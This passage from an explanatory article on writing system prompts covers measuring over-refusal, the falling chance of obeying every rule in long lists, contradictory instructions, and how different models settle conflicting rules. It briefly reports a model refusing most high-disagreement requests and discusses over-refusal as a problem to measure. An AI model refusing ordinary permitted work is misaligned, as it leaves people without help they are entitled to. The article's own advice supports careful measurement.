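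The study doesn't give an over-refusal rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the high-disagreement requests, but a model should refuse some of them. To measure over-refusal, developers need requests that people have already labelled as harmless. They should pair each with a similar harmful request, because a patch that reduces refusals of both hasn't taught the model to distinguish them. The twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle these requests better.

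### Following many rules at once

A model is less likely to follow every rule in a longer list, even when none of the rules conflict. If it follows each applicable rule 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it follows all n rules is 0.99ⁿ.

| Applicable rules | Chance of following all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

To follow all 100 rules in 95% of its answers, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.95% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. This is only a rough guide. Mistakes tend to occur together, which raises the chance of a perfect answer, but each new rule may make the model less reliable on the others. Developers can measure the effect on their own prompts by keeping the task fixed and varying the number of rules. They should record both how often the model follows every rule and how often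 it follows each rule on average, because the average can stay high while perfect answers become rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that short prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than long lists of steps. Repeated patching tends to turn a prompt into such a list, because each patch adds a step or prohibition.

### Whether good judgement makes contradictions harmless

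A capable model can often work out what the writers meant, so contradictions in prose may matter less than contradictions in logic. A retail agent prompt in OpenAI's GPT-5 guide gives some support to this view. It requires the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the customer's query before ending its turn, but also to get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling an order. Taken literally, these rules prevent the agent from cancelling anything, because it has to end its turn to get the confirmation, but any sensible reader would conclude that it should stop and ask.

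However, using judgement to handle contradictions can make a model perform worse. According to OpenAI, contradictory instructions can hurt GPT-5 more than other models, because it puts effort into trying to reconcile them instead of picking one at random. Several early users found contradictions in their prompts, and OpenAI says removing them greatly improved GPT-5's performance. It gives no figures and was promoting a tool that removes contradictions, but its explanation is plausible.

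More importantly, some conflicts have no obvious solution, unlike the choice between handling an emergency and looking something up in a database. The clinic should decide whether to book an urgent appointment for a patient who hasn't agreed to it. If the prompt leaves this open, the outcome will depend on the model, and different models are likely to behave differently. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 9,245 requests on which the responses of Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed strongly, and 21,953 on which those of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did. A business that switches to a cheaper model from the same company may therefore get different decisions from the same prompt.

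The study compared different models, so it doesn't show how often one model gives different answers to the same request. A team can measure this by sending a request on which the rules conflict 20 times and counting the outcomes. If newer models are more consistent, contradictions will cause fewer surprises, but a consistent choice can still be wrong for the business. Asking another model to settle the conflict doesn't solve this either, since the models used as judges in the study often disagreed.

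A priority order, like the one for the aisle robot, can settle conflicts between rules of different rank. Otherwise, the writers have to decide what should happen and state it as an exception. For example, a sample prompt in OpenAI's newer guide encourages the model to keep working but has it stop before irreversible or destructive actions. For serious actions, it is safer to enforce the rule outside the model as well. The clinic could decide what should happen when an urgent patient refuses an appointment, write that into the prompt, and have the booking tool reject any appointment without consent recorded in the chart.
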